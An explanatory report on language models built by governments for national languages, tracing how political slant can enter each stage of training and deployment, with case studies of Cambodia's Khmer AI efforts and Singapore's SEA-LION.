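# Language models built by governments for their own languages, and the risks of public reliance on them

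## What government-backed language models are and how values enter them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Most are made by companies in the United States and China, which together account for 73 percent of existing models, according to figures in a January 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Since about 2022, governments elsewhere have begun to pay for their own models, usually with the national language as the first reason. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Thailand has ThaiLLM, Latin American countries have Latam-GPT, and Cambodia plans a Khmer version of ChatGPT.

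A government-backed model is a language model that a state builds, funds, or steers through a public institute or a contracted firm. Officials often describe such projects as "sovereign AI", the policy aim of national control over AI models, data or computing. The two terms overlap only in part. A country can pursue sovereign AI with data centres and no model, and sellers also use the term. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) documents that the American chipmaker NVIDIA labels its own multilingual models "sovereign-ai".

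### Three forms

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these projects by who does the work. In the simplest form, a ministry or agency builds the model itself and keeps full control. New York City did this on a small scale with a legal chatbot that cost more than $600,000. The city shut the chatbot down after it gave unreliable advice.

Many of the better-known national models come from publicly funded institutes that make their own technical decisions. For example, AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, Swiss public research institutions developed Apertus, and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built BgGPT. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) reports a government investment of $100 million in BgGPT.

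In the remaining form, the government works through a company, which may be a state-owned enterprise, a joint venture, or a private firm that the government can steer. In November 2025 France and Germany announced such a partnership with the firms Mistral and SAP, to run AI systems for public administration in European data centres under a board of European nationals. The boundary of this category is unclear, since every company obeys some government's laws. Lu and colleagues include companies over which the state has enough leverage, by contract, regulation or strategy, for national objectives to come first.

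### Why global models serve some languages badly

Khmer has about 17 million speakers but little digital text to train on, which makes it a low-resource language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that Khmer makes up 0.009 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. English makes up 41 percent. The Khmer figure is probably too low, because the software that identifies languages misses pages in non-Latin scripts, but even if it were ten times higher, English's share would still be more than 400 times as large.

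Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into another language and back, and had three of those models judge how much of the meaning survived. Scores closely followed the language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share), but they also varied widely between models. On the harder sentences translated into Khmer and back, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 out of 1 in July 2026, while two models from Mistral scored 0.03. The best global models can therefore now handle Khmer, though some current ones still cannot.

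Models are weaker at the finer points of the language. In the same project, linguists wrote sentences to trick models into misjudging grammar. One Khmer sentence, about buying two sets of clothes, uses the wrong counting word for clothing, and four of five models missed the mistake. On the full Khmer set, the two models with the best average across all languages did no better than guessing. Because the linguists kept only sentences that had already fooled several models, this result shows that weak spots exist but is poor evidence of how often an ordinary Khmer speaker would run into one.

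A second handicap comes from how models read text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Its makers build its vocabulary from sample text by starting with single bytes (the units in which computers store characters) and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single tokens, but a Khmer character takes three bytes to store, and few of those bytes merge if the sample contained little Khmer.

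Agarwal and Gupta (2025), in *Languages are Modalities*, give an example using the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2. An English sentence takes 16 tokens, while the same sentence in Khmer takes 104, or 6.5 times as many. When they wrote the Khmer in Latin letters, the count fell to 35, so most of the excess comes from the script rather than the language.

A single sentence could be a fluke. The general measure is a ratio over a long text that exists in both languages:

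ratio = tokens for the text in Khmer ÷ tokens for the same text in English

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, computed the ratio for tokenizers in current use, on about two thousand sentences of translated news. The last column below shows a context window of 128,000 tokens (the amount of text a model can take in at once) divided by this ratio, which gives the amount of English text that would carry the same content.

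| Tokenizer | Khmer ratio | French ratio | English equivalent of a window full of Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 | 2.43 | 1.41 | about 53,000 tokens |
| OpenAI o200k | 3.24 | 1.36 | about 40,000 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 6.27 | 1.56 | about 20,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 6.46 | 1.55 | about 20,000 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 8.50 | 1.58 | about 15,000 |
| Mistral Tekken | 14.32 | 1.31 | about 9,000 |

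Providers usually charge by the token, so a higher ratio makes Khmer more expensive to process. It is less clear that a high ratio limits quality. Mistral's tokenizer has the highest ratio, and several Mistral models score near the bottom of the Khmer translation test, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.79 on the same test with a ratio above 6.

### One question, step by step

In a hypothetical country, soldiers broke up a dock strike forty years ago, and people died. The official account is that strikers fired first, but survivors say the crowd had no guns. A student now asks the national chatbot who fired first. The answer may have a slant, which is a consistent lean in what a model says or leaves out on a disputed matter. A slant can enter at seven points, and the people responsible are not always the same.

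The developers first assemble a corpus, the body of text the model trains on. They decide which languages to include, which is a political choice in a country like Indonesia, with more than 700 languages. They also choose the sources, which depends a good deal on what they may legally copy. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch partly so that it could keep to text free of copyright claims. The Carnegie Endowment reports that SEA-LION's training text was 13 percent Southeast Asian languages and 64 percent English, while less than half a percent of LLaMA 2's, from Meta, was Southeast Asian. In a small language, official gazettes, schoolbooks and state broadcasts may be the easiest large collections to get. If most of the texts on a subject repeat the official account, the model tends to repeat it too, whether or not anyone intended that.

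At the next stage, the engineers who divide up the tokenizer's vocabulary decide which languages cost less to use, though they cannot hide an opinion about the harbour in a token. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared seven tokenizers and concluded that this division matters more than the size of the vocabulary. Even a modest share of the sample text can help a language considerably. When Serval trained small French–English tokenizers, raising French from none of the sample text to a quarter of it cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Home-built tokenizers gain something from this. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a Hindi ratio of 1.31 for India's Sarvam-30B and 1.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ratio was 4.78 for the older GPT-4, so OpenAI had closed most of the gap itself. If the dockworkers in our example spoke a minority language that the national tokenizer neglects,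 their grandchildren would pay more to ask the question in that language and could fit less evidence beside it.

Training on the corpus then yields a base model, which predicts text but does not yet answer as an assistant. Many governments skip this step and instead continue pretraining a foreign base model on new text, often in a new language, because this takes much less computation. According to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, Apertus took about 6 million hours of processor time to train from scratch, while a SEA-LION model of the same size, built on Meta's Llama 3, took about 76,000. The new model normally keeps the old tokenizer, and it also keeps whatever its first developers put in. In 2024 a quarter of new Southeast Asian models used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Carnegie Endowment asks whether they inherited Chinese political sensitivities alongside the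 Western leanings that developers were trying to escape. In the harbour example, a foreign base model might contain the foreign press's version in English, while the added national text contains the official one, so the answer could change with the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites research in which portrayals of contested figures varied with both the maker of the model and the language of the prompt.

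In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example questions and answers so that it follows requests. Whoever writes the examples sets the tone, including when to take a side and when to say that accounts differ. This step seems to influence the model more than its size suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned the same base models on two popular sets of examples, neither designed to teach views on immigration, and asked them 550 value-laden questions during training. On immigration, one set raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The other hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

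For low-resource languages, instruction examples are often written by a foreign language model. Agarwal and Gupta, short of Khmer instruction data, had a Llama model write theirs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained small models on the output of larger ones that leaned towards one group's opinions, and the small models picked up the lean even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

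Liu and colleagues also measured how a lopsided set of examples produces a lopsided model. They took American survey questions on which two groups disagree (Democrats and Republicans, for instance) and mixed the two groups' majority answers in eleven proportions, from all one side to all the other. Their agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. A model that reproduced a 70/30 mix exactly would score 0.7. Models that answered directly scored higher, while those that first wrote out their reasoning stayed close to the mix. The lean also appeared, more weakly, on questions the examples had not covered. The experiment used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and American disputes, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a national chatbot. If the pattern does, a team could tilt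 the harbour answer somewhat without writing any examples about the harbour.

The next step is preference tuning, in which raters or written rules determine the better of two answers and training moves the model towards it. An instruction such as "prefer answers that protect national unity" would take effect at this step. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference tuning on a standard set of comparisons changed the model's views little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values, although under one method support for climate action rose by 27 points. The model's views did shift when they deliberately built pairs that differed in values. However, preference tuning is poor at correcting an existing lean. Liu and colleagues applied a common form of it, with balanced examples, to eleven versions of a model with different partisan leans, and each stayed close to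 its original position. A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly balanced set brought all eleven back to a politically even position.

The last two steps happen while people use the system. Retrieval means fetching documents from a chosen collection for the model to answer from. Governments like it because the model can work from their own files, but the choice of collection can slant the answers. If an agency includes the official inquiry into the strike and leaves out the survivors' testimony, the chatbot can quote its sources accurately and still give only one side. An answer-time filter is a rule or second program that blocks or replaces questions or answers. It could replace the harbour answer with a polite refusal, and an operator can change the filter in an afternoon without retraining anything.

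These late steps make outside checking harder. Some states publish their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run, test, or change the model. A researcher can then examine the effects of training, but not the document collection or the filter on the government's server. The student reading the model's paragraph cannot tell which step shaped it.

### The reasons governments give

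Lu and colleagues give a detailed case for building government-backed language models. Several of them worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they write as insiders, but their reasons match what officials say elsewhere.

Language access is the main reason for building a domestic model, and the Khmer figures above support it, though more for the cheaper foreign models a poor ministry might afford than for the strongest ones. Cultural fit is a close second. A model's answers should take account of local customs and taboos, and should not apply another country's law to a legal question. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) describes governments promoting domestic models as familiar with local contexts. *Same question, different history* supports the complaint about foreign models, listing studies in which their answers to global surveys leaned towards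 American and European positions. A foreign model would have its own slant on the harbour question, or perhaps have no information about it.

Control of data is a more practical concern, because another state's laws may reach citizens' records that an agency sends to a foreign provider. The founder of INSAIT, the institute behind BgGPT, told the press that the model's data stays in Bulgaria. Independence from foreign firms also involves bargaining power and licences. AI Singapore's team decided to train its own model partly because, when the project began, the licence for Meta's first Llama model did not allow commercial use. Independence can also affect a country's standing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, quotes the head of Serbia's e-government services on a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". He also notes that Spain, which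 in 2022 set aside €1 billion over five years for its languages, aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, so countries there may come to depend on Spain.

Continuity of service is another concern. A vendor can raise prices, alter a model or withdraw it, and a crisis may cut off access. Something similar has happened further up the supply chain. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, the American firm Scale AI closed its data-labelling platform to entire countries overnight.

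A government could meet the demands for data control and continuity by running somebody else's open-weights model, unaltered, on its own machines. Adapting a model to the country's language and culture requires new training, which lets the state or its contractor influence the model's answers.

### One source for many people

Lu and colleagues write that language models "control the narrative layer of citizen interaction" by framing issues and marking out which conclusions count as reasonable. They use this to argue for ownership, because a government that depends on a foreign model may lose influence over how that model treats history or national identity. For citizens, this control is also the central worry about government-backed models. One state-backed system could become many people's main source of information, and the state would then influence the answer they all receive to the harbour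 question.

States have used language policy for control before. Kayser-Bril recalls that in the mid-1930s Moscow required every language in the Soviet Union to use the Cyrillic alphabet. A chatbot would reach further into daily life than an alphabet does. But a slanted model poses this risk only if people rely on it, meaning that they use it as a main source without checking it against others. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how far people do that with any chatbot. Singapore and Switzerland do not require anyone to use their models, which are available alongside commercial ones, and Lu and colleagues warn governments that they may struggle to attract users.

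The danger is greater where people have few good alternatives, either because foreign models handle the language badly or because the state blocks them. Foreign models' poor handling of a language is also the best reason for a government to build its own. If foreign chatbots work badly in Khmer, Khmer speakers have the most to gain from a good Khmer model, but they also have the fewest other places to ask the same question.

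## Cambodia: from a Khmer version of ChatGPT to Khmer tools run by the state

On 8 March 2023, Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications announced that its digital committee had been using ChatGPT for six months and had discussed offering it in Khmer to institutions and the public. According to Cambodianess' *Experts Warn of Danger of Broad Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the committee used the chatbot for administrative work, personnel matters, writing and translation, and called it "our assistant". The six-month figure cannot be quite right, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

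The ministry was in talks with the software's developers, according to The Laotian Times' *Cambodian Ministry Plans Khmer Version of ChatGPT*. Neither The Laotian Times nor Cambodianess gives OpenAI's side, and Cambodianess could not reach the ministry's spokesperson to ask about a launch date or limits on use. Within weeks, the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology (CADT), a public training and research institute, had connected ChatGPT to Sok Chea, its Khmer-speaking robot greeter, according to The Star's *ChatGPT linked to Khmer-speaking robot greeter* (2023).

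Most Cambodians could not easily use ChatGPT in any language at that point, because location restrictions blocked anyone without a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. *Digital pioneer bridges AI language divide* (Hong, 2023) reported in August that preparations for the Khmer version were still under way and that the committee was discussing the particular features of Khmer with the developers.

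### A change of plan

There is no sign that a Khmer version of ChatGPT ever launched. By 2026 the ministry was describing a different project, its own open-source Khmer language model. In a January press release, it said that the model and a national data centre would launch "in the near future", as Chea reported in *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026). The release was about Cambodia's rise from 145th to 118th of 195 countries in an international ranking of governments' readiness for AI. The ministry expected the model and the data centre to lift the country further.

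Later statements leave it unclear whether Cambodia has finished a Khmer model. In May 2026 the telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, described the country's progress at a technology conference in Singapore. Lim's *Minister Shares Cambodia's Digital Advancements at ATxSG 2026* (2026) mentions the data centre, a research centre, AI literacy programmes and work on a national strategy, but no Khmer model. On 15 June the minister told about 75 AI officials that the ministry's achievements included "the creation of a Large Language Model", according to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026). That could mean a finished model or one still in training, and no public release is known.

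The state would have had less influence over the model under the 2023 plan, because OpenAI would presumably have trained it and the ministry could only have bargained over its behaviour or added documents and filters on top. A ministry that builds its own model can make choices at every step, starting with the training text. If it also publishes the weights, as "open-source" implies, outsiders could test the model more thoroughly than they can test ChatGPT.

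OpenAI's ordinary models have become much better at Khmer without a special version. GPT-5.5 did well in July 2026 on the Khmer translation test by Burkert and colleagues. Khmer speakers who can use such a strong model already have much of what the ministry proposed in 2023. However, Chuor (2026), a researcher at CADT, wrote in *Local languages and cultural data are essential for inclusive AI*, also in July 2026, that leading models remain weak in Khmer and may reproduce cultural biases that do not fit the country. Chuor gives no scores, but both judgements can be true, because a model can translate the meaning of a sentence into Khmer and still use the wrong counting word or miss a point of etiquette.

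### The tools that exist instead

Several Khmer projects have started since 2023, and the state runs only some of them.

| Project | Who runs it | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateKH, a Khmer–English translator | The ministry | Free to the public, second version since January 2026 |
| Khmer large language model | The ministry | Announced, no known release |
| Khmer text and speech collection, model research | CADT | In progress |
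| Khmer data for SEA-LION | AI Forum Cambodia and AI Singapore | Agreement signed in January 2025 |
| KIDAI-A, a document assistant | Unnamed developers who want ministries as partners | Local prototype |
| UAI, a Khmer chatbot | One university student | Khmer service suspended in August 2023 |

The ministry introduced TranslateKH on 25 November 2024. It built the translator on about 15 million translated sentences from general conversation and national and international media, and put its accuracy at 97 percent, according to The Phnom Penh Post (2024). That figure means little because the newspaper does not explain what counted as accurate. A translator could get 97 percent of the words right and still reverse the meaning of a sentence by dropping a "not".

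In January 2026 the ministry released a second version that uses a large language model. According to Chea's *MPTC Officially Launches Translation App for Enhancing English-Khmer Translation* (2026), the ministry says this version translates by context rather than by sentence construction. This should help with Khmer, where the right word for "you" depends on the listener's age and rank, which a single sentence may not reveal. Cambodia Investment Review's *Cambodia Launches TranslateKH to Support Business Efficiency and Strengthen Digital Sovereignty* reports the ministry's view that the tool is about as accurate as Google Translate, but cites no test. The tool works offline and needs no account, and the ministry says it stores no information about users.

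A translation tool has fewer opportunities to slant information than a chatbot. It could soften a word, but it cannot easily leave out the dock strikers' testimony if the user has pasted it in. TranslateKH may even reduce people's dependence on official sources, because it lets those who read only Khmer follow the foreign press.

KIDAI-A, short for Khmer Intelligent Document AI Agent, is closer to a chatbot. It is meant to let officials, businesses and citizens ask questions about official documents and get summaries in Khmer. *Khmer Intelligent Document AI Agent (KIDAI-A)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, lists it as proposed or under development. The entry names no developer. It mentions subscriptions, target customers and a search for ministries willing to develop the system jointly, so KIDAI-A may be a private venture seeking state backing.

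The prototype relies on retrieval. In such a system, software turns scanned pages into text, cuts the text into passages, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a user's question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. KIDAI-A's developers have loaded more than 406 government documents. An official who wants to know what a regulation requires may find the answer in that collection. If the collection covered the strike at all, the student with the harbour question would get the government's account.

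The developers call the system "fully sovereign" because everything stays on local machines, so government data does not leave Cambodia. But it uses foreign language models: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The team built its own speech recognition, using more than 500 hours of audio, and its own software for reading Khmer pages. It expects KIDAI-A to cut the time government staff spend processing documents by 60 to 80 percent, but the entry reports no trial in any office.

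CADT gathers much of the data. By 2025 it had collected about 500 million tokens of Khmer text, 600,000 PDF files and 4,000 hours of audio, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). How much text 500 million tokens represent depends on the tokenizer, which UNESCO does not name. By the ratios Serval computed, they carry as much content as about 206 million English tokens if CADT counted with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, but only about 59 million if it counted with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer.

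The academy has also worked on Neak Pean HealthTech, a Khmer chatbot for preliminary health assessments in a country short of medical staff (ITU, *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact*, 2024). In June 2025, the academy invited researchers and students to a workshop on the progress of a Khmer large language model (CADT, 2025). It is unclear whether this is the model the ministry later promised.

In a separate effort, AI Forum Cambodia signed an agreement with AI Singapore in January 2025 to improve SEA-LION's Khmer. The Better Cambodia quoted William Tjhi of AI Singapore as saying that the Khmer "base foundation itself is not strong enough" for advanced instruction tasks, meaning that the base model had been trained on too little Khmer for instruction tuning to help much. The partners therefore planned to start by collecting raw text, partly by converting PDFs and transcribing speech.

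Private developers have worked on the same problem with far less money. Pang Voreh Uddom, a 20-year-old Cambodian student at an Australian university, released UAI in late April 2023, while the ministry was still in talks about ChatGPT. UAI answered questions in Khmer and English. Uddom first limited it to 100 users at $3 each. He then made it free, but it crashed as more people joined. By August he had suspended the Khmer service because he could not afford the fees for the commercial model behind it. Hong does not break down the costs, but per-token fees probably made Khmer more expensive than English.

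Later private projects have avoided some of that expense or aimed at a narrower task. Cambodian developers trained *Bayon*, a model published on the sharing site Hugging Face, from scratch on Khmer text, using a 5,000-entry tokenizer made for Khmer script. Kiripost's *Making AI Listen to Khmer* describes Smean AI, a start-up by five young Cambodians that transcribes and summarises Khmer speech. The state therefore has no monopoly on Khmer AI, although a ministry is unlikely to run out of money in four months, as a student can.

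### Why there is so little Khmer text

Khmer makes up a tiny share of the web for several reasons. The script is hard to type, so many people send voice messages instead, which leave no text for a web archive to copy. ITU cites a 2018 report by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that half of all voice messages (presumably those on the company's own services) came from Cambodia. Also, only about 61 percent of Cambodians used the internet in 2023.

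The text that does exist is hard for software to use. Khmer stacks consonants and joins characters into complex shapes, so programs that convert scanned pages into text make many mistakes. Ordinary Khmer writing puts no spaces between words, and people can type the same visible word as different sequences of characters, which a computer treats as different words. Kaing, Dabre and colleagues show in *PrahokBART* that handling these details carefully helps. They trained a compact model on selected Khmer and English text, after separating the words and making the spelling consistent. It outperformed mBART50, a strong multilingual model, at translating, summarising and writing headlines.

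Government policy adds to the shortage. Cambodia has no law that gives people a right to official information, though one is in preparation. UNESCO cites an international survey of open data in which the country scored 42 out of 100 and ranked 152nd of 198. Ministries hold a good deal of Khmer writing that outside developers cannot easily get. A ministry that trains its own model can use these files, which gives it an advantage over a student or a foreign company. Using them would also tilt the corpus towards official writing, even if nobody in the ministry wanted to influence the model's opinions.

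Besides text, Chuor lists shortages of people who can annotate data and train models, and of processors to train them on.

### Two worries from 2023

The ministry's announcement in March 2023 immediately drew a warning from Chy Sophat, a Cambodian digital security specialist. He told Cambodianess that ChatGPT would help people who are not good at research and lighten their workload, but he feared that heavy users, especially students, would lose the ability to think critically and form new ideas. He wanted a policy or regulation to limit its use. Some Cambodian universities had already banned it and threatened to deduct marks from students who used it in online exams.

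Sophat offered no measurements, and his argument applies to any chatbot, including an accurate and politically neutral one. It also matters for government-backed models, because a person who has stopped checking answers will not notice a slant. Uddom similarly told his own users not to rely entirely on UAI's output, since it drew on both accurate and inaccurate material from Google.

The other worry was that a chatbot would miss things that people in a country like Cambodia know but cannot safely publish. David Hutt, a journalist and researcher on Southeast Asian politics, raised it in spring 2023 in Radio Free Asia's *ChatGPT and unwritten truths in Southeast Asia's autocracies*. In authoritarian states, he argued, many people know through rumour and gossip about corruption and brutality that no newspaper prints, and someone who repeats it online may go to prison. A language model learns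 mainly from published text, most of which in such a country comes from the government and the newspapers aligned with it. Its answers will therefore repeat the official version, even if its makers have no political aims.

Hutt expected the problem to reinforce itself. Officials could use language models to write endless propaganda, which later models would be trained on. Governments would also have a new reason to close independent newspapers, since models can't summarise reporting that was never published. He noted that Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had both jailed critics and drowned them out with his own Facebook posts.

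### Testing Hutt's argument

Part of this is nearly self-evident, since a model cannot learn from its training text a fact that nobody wrote down. But a model that merely lacks the fact could respond that it has no information, or that the official account is the only one available. Hutt's conclusion follows only if the model will present the official account as the truth.

Hutt's own evidence on this point is thin. He asked an older version of ChatGPT whether it could detect rumours in authoritarian countries. It recommended trusted journalists, international organisations and computer analysis of social media, and it treated rumours as false by definition. That assumption matters in places where a true story may circulate only as a rumour. But a chatbot's description of how it would handle rumours is a poor guide to what it does. Hutt could have learned more by asking about a particular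 event in both Khmer and English and comparing the answers with what witnesses said.

Hutt also asked whether a model would balance one article from an independent newspaper against a hundred from a state-run one. If a model reproduced that mixture, the independent version would appear in about 1 percent of its answers. The share might be even lower, since Liu and colleagues found that training can exaggerate a lopsided mix. But developers usually remove duplicate text, so a hundred reprints of one agency story may count as only a few. Hutt had no experiments on this question to draw on in 2023, but researchers have since measured how state media in a model's training text affects its answers.

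Some of the supposedly unwritten truths are written down. By Hutt's account, the rumours now spread mostly on social media, where many exist as text. Foreign reporters and Cambodians abroad also write about the country, often in English, and a global model is trained on their writing. Hutt's argument is strongest for matters that never reach the foreign press. Cambodians' fondness for voice messages strengthens it further, because some of what they tell each other about these matters is never written.

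A border conflict with Thailand later produced a case that counts against his prediction. On 23 December 2025 the telecommunications and information ministries issued a joint directive urging the public to stop sharing content from Thailand or from unclear sources. *The Public Urged to Stop Sharing Unverified Thai-Origin Content on Social Media* (2025), from the state news agency AKP, reports the ministries' complaint that AI systems, "including ChatGPT and Gemini", were increasingly processing and passing on misleading claims, which foreign audiences might take for fact. If the ministries were right about the chatbots, the output of the leading foreign systems was not limited to Cambodia's official account, even on a matter of national security.

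This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AKP quotes no chatbot answer and the ministries were judging claims made by the other side in an armed conflict. Foreign media also covered the fighting, unlike the unreported local abuses that Hutt had in mind. The chatbots may have found the Thai material by searching the web when asked, in which case their training had little to do with their answers. A system that repeats one government's claims because they are plentiful online is also doing roughly what Hutt described, with a different government as the source. Still, the episode does count against the idea that each state will automatically get its own version from a global model.

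The rest of the directive fits his argument better. The ministries treated official channels and recognised national media as the sources of truth. They asked people to report and block Thai pages and react to them with Facebook's "Angry" button, and encouraged Cambodians to keep publishing their country's perspective on the major platforms. AKP mentions no plan to influence AI systems this way, but many such posts would add to the text that later models learn from.

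Hutt was writing about foreign technology, but his argument is more convincing for a model that the state builds. ChatGPT is trained on publications from many countries, and a Cambodian ministry cannot remove the Thai ones, but it can leave them out of its own corpus or document collection. A government that regards foreign chatbots as carriers of enemy disinformation also has a new reason to want its own. Nobody outside the ministry can yet test whether its Khmer model's answers about the border would meet the directive's standard.

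### Controls in force and safeguards in draft

The state already has wide powers over what Cambodians can read online. Under a proclamation known as Prakas 170, three ministries police websites and social media for content that could disrupt national security, public order or cultural values. According to UNESCO, the information ministry acts against unauthorised publications, and the interior ministry investigates and shuts down illegal activity online. The telecommunications ministry oversees internet providers, enforces content filtering and helps block unlawful material. The grounds are broad enough that an official could apply them to a good deal of ordinary journalism. UNESCO's account is unlikely to exaggerate these powers, because the telecommunications ministry led the assessment with CADT and the minister signed a foreword.

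The ministry building the Khmer model also enforces internet filtering. Since April 2025 it has also had the government's mandate to lead on AI governance, so it would help write the rules for its own product. Filtering a state chatbot's answers would extend work it already does. Officials' public remarks give some idea of what such a filter might cover. At a 2024 discussion of AI and digital democracy, the head of the government's spokesperson unit, Pen Bona, complained that online technology had become a platform for insulting the country's leaders and even the king, according to The Phnom Penh Post. He also warned about cloned voices and faces, which worry governments of every kind.

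The rules that might protect users are less advanced. The draft law on personal data would give people rights to see, correct and erase data held about them but, as drafted, it covers only private organisations. It would therefore not hold the ministry to its promise about TranslateKH or protect questions typed into a state chatbot. The draft provides for a separate data protection regulator, but UNESCO notes that this may change because the subject falls within the telecommunications ministry's remit. When UNESCO made its assessment, public bodies did not have to tell citizens that they were using AI or assess its ethical effects beforehand. The ministry was then drafting a guideline on AI ethics.

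The national AI strategy is also still a draft. Rajah & Tann's *Announcement on the Progress of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) records that the ministry opened it to public consultation in June 2025, with six priorities and 41 measures. The priorities include skills, data and infrastructure, digital government, and ethical and responsible AI. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030, but OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) still listed it as a draft in June 2026. The draft provides for quarterly monitoring, reports every six months and a final evaluation by the end of 2030. All of that monitoring would stay inside the government, under the Digital Government Committee, which The Laotian Times named as the planner of the Khmer ChatGPT.

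Prime Minister Hun Manet, who succeeded his father Hun Sen in 2023, has presented AI as partly a question of sovereignty. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said Cambodia would work with China and other partners towards AI that is "respectful of national sovereignty", according to AKP's *Cambodia Ready to Work with China and Global Partners* (2026).

On 2 October 2026 Cambodia's prime minister advised more than 2,000 graduates in Phnom Penh to learn to use AI but "do not rely on it for decision", and said that schools should not let students depend on it entirely. He gave two reasons, both of which were already worries in 2023. He said that human judgement draws on culture, emotion and circumstances that a machine cannot fully capture, and that a system with inaccurate or incomplete data will give unreliable results. AKP's *Cambodian PM Calls for Responsible Use of AI, Warns Against Over-usage*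 (2026) does not mention the planned Khmer model or who should decide whether its data is accurate.

It is hard to say how many Cambodians would rely on a state chatbot. UNESCO cites a 2022 index of 100 countries in which Cambodia ranked 36th for trust in information from social media, but 65th for trust in government websites and apps and 76th for trust in non-government ones. These rankings compare Cambodia with other countries and do not measure what share of Cambodians trusts each source. They suggest that an official chatbot would have to compete with Facebook and Telegram, where rumours already circulate.

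## Singapore's SEA-LION and Thailand's ThaiLLM

Singapore and Thailand have released their models with open weights, while Cambodia has only announced a Khmer model. Singapore funds SEA-LION but offers it to all of Southeast Asia, a region of more than 680 million people. ThaiLLM is a national model for Thai. Officials promote both as a remedy for foreign models' limited coverage of the region, but both are now built on foreign base models.

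### A regional model paid for by one state

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is one of two model families in a S$70 million programme. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the programme in 2023 with money from the National Research Foundation, a government body, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. The other family, MERaLiON, specialises in speech. The budget also covers computing and the training of engineers, so SEA-LION receives only part of it.

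The government's stated ambitions for the model are modest. Tan (2025), a minister of state, told developers in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". AI Singapore, which develops it, runs a public test site but mainly wants firms and charities to build services on the model. Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, describes one such service in Thailand, which helps migrant workers with cross-border legal disputes. People who use such a service may not know that its answers come from SEA-LION.

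The SEA-LION family covers 11 languages: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay, Thai, Burmese, Lao, Filipino, Tamil and Khmer. IMDA now counts more than 13, including Javanese and Sundanese. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch on text that was 63 percent English, 13 percent Southeast Asian languages and about 9 percent Chinese, according to BusinessWorld's *Biased GPT?* (early 2024). Leslie Teo, who leads AI products at AI Singapore, said the 13 percent share was larger than any other major model's.

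Later versions continue the pretraining of other developers' models. By early 2026 AI Singapore had used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss Apertus. Whether SEA-LION has learned any Khmer therefore depends on the version. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that a Gemma-based version was trained on about 500 billion tokens in all 11 languages, while a Qwen-based one was trained on about 100 billion tokens in seven languages, which did not include Khmer or Lao.

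### How AI Singapore trained the 2025 models

Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of the training in *SEA-LION*. They started from two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and trained each on 200 billion more tokens. They first tested different mixes of text in short trials of 10 billion tokens, then settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code. The English helps prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses skills it already had when it trains on new material. The 55 percent appears to include Chinese, which the first model's figures listed separately, so the rise from 13 percent is smaller than it looks.

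Most of the text came from the open web and public collections such as Wikipedia. The team ran language-identification software over Common Crawl to find pages in the right languages. Ng and colleagues list no government archive among their sources, and Singapore's ministries would have had little text in Thai or Vietnamese to offer anyway.

SEA-LION's instruction tuning had two rounds. The first used about 9.5 million question-and-answer pairs, mostly in English and mostly about reasoning, mathematics and code. The second used about 7.3 million, including 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that were generated by larger Gemma and Qwen models. The paper also mentions examples written by native speakers but doesn't give a number. By its count, nearly all the instruction data in languages such as Thai and Indonesian came from Google or Alibaba models.

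The team then used a form of preference tuning that raises the probability of the better answer, averaged over its length, until it exceeds that of the worse one by a set margin.

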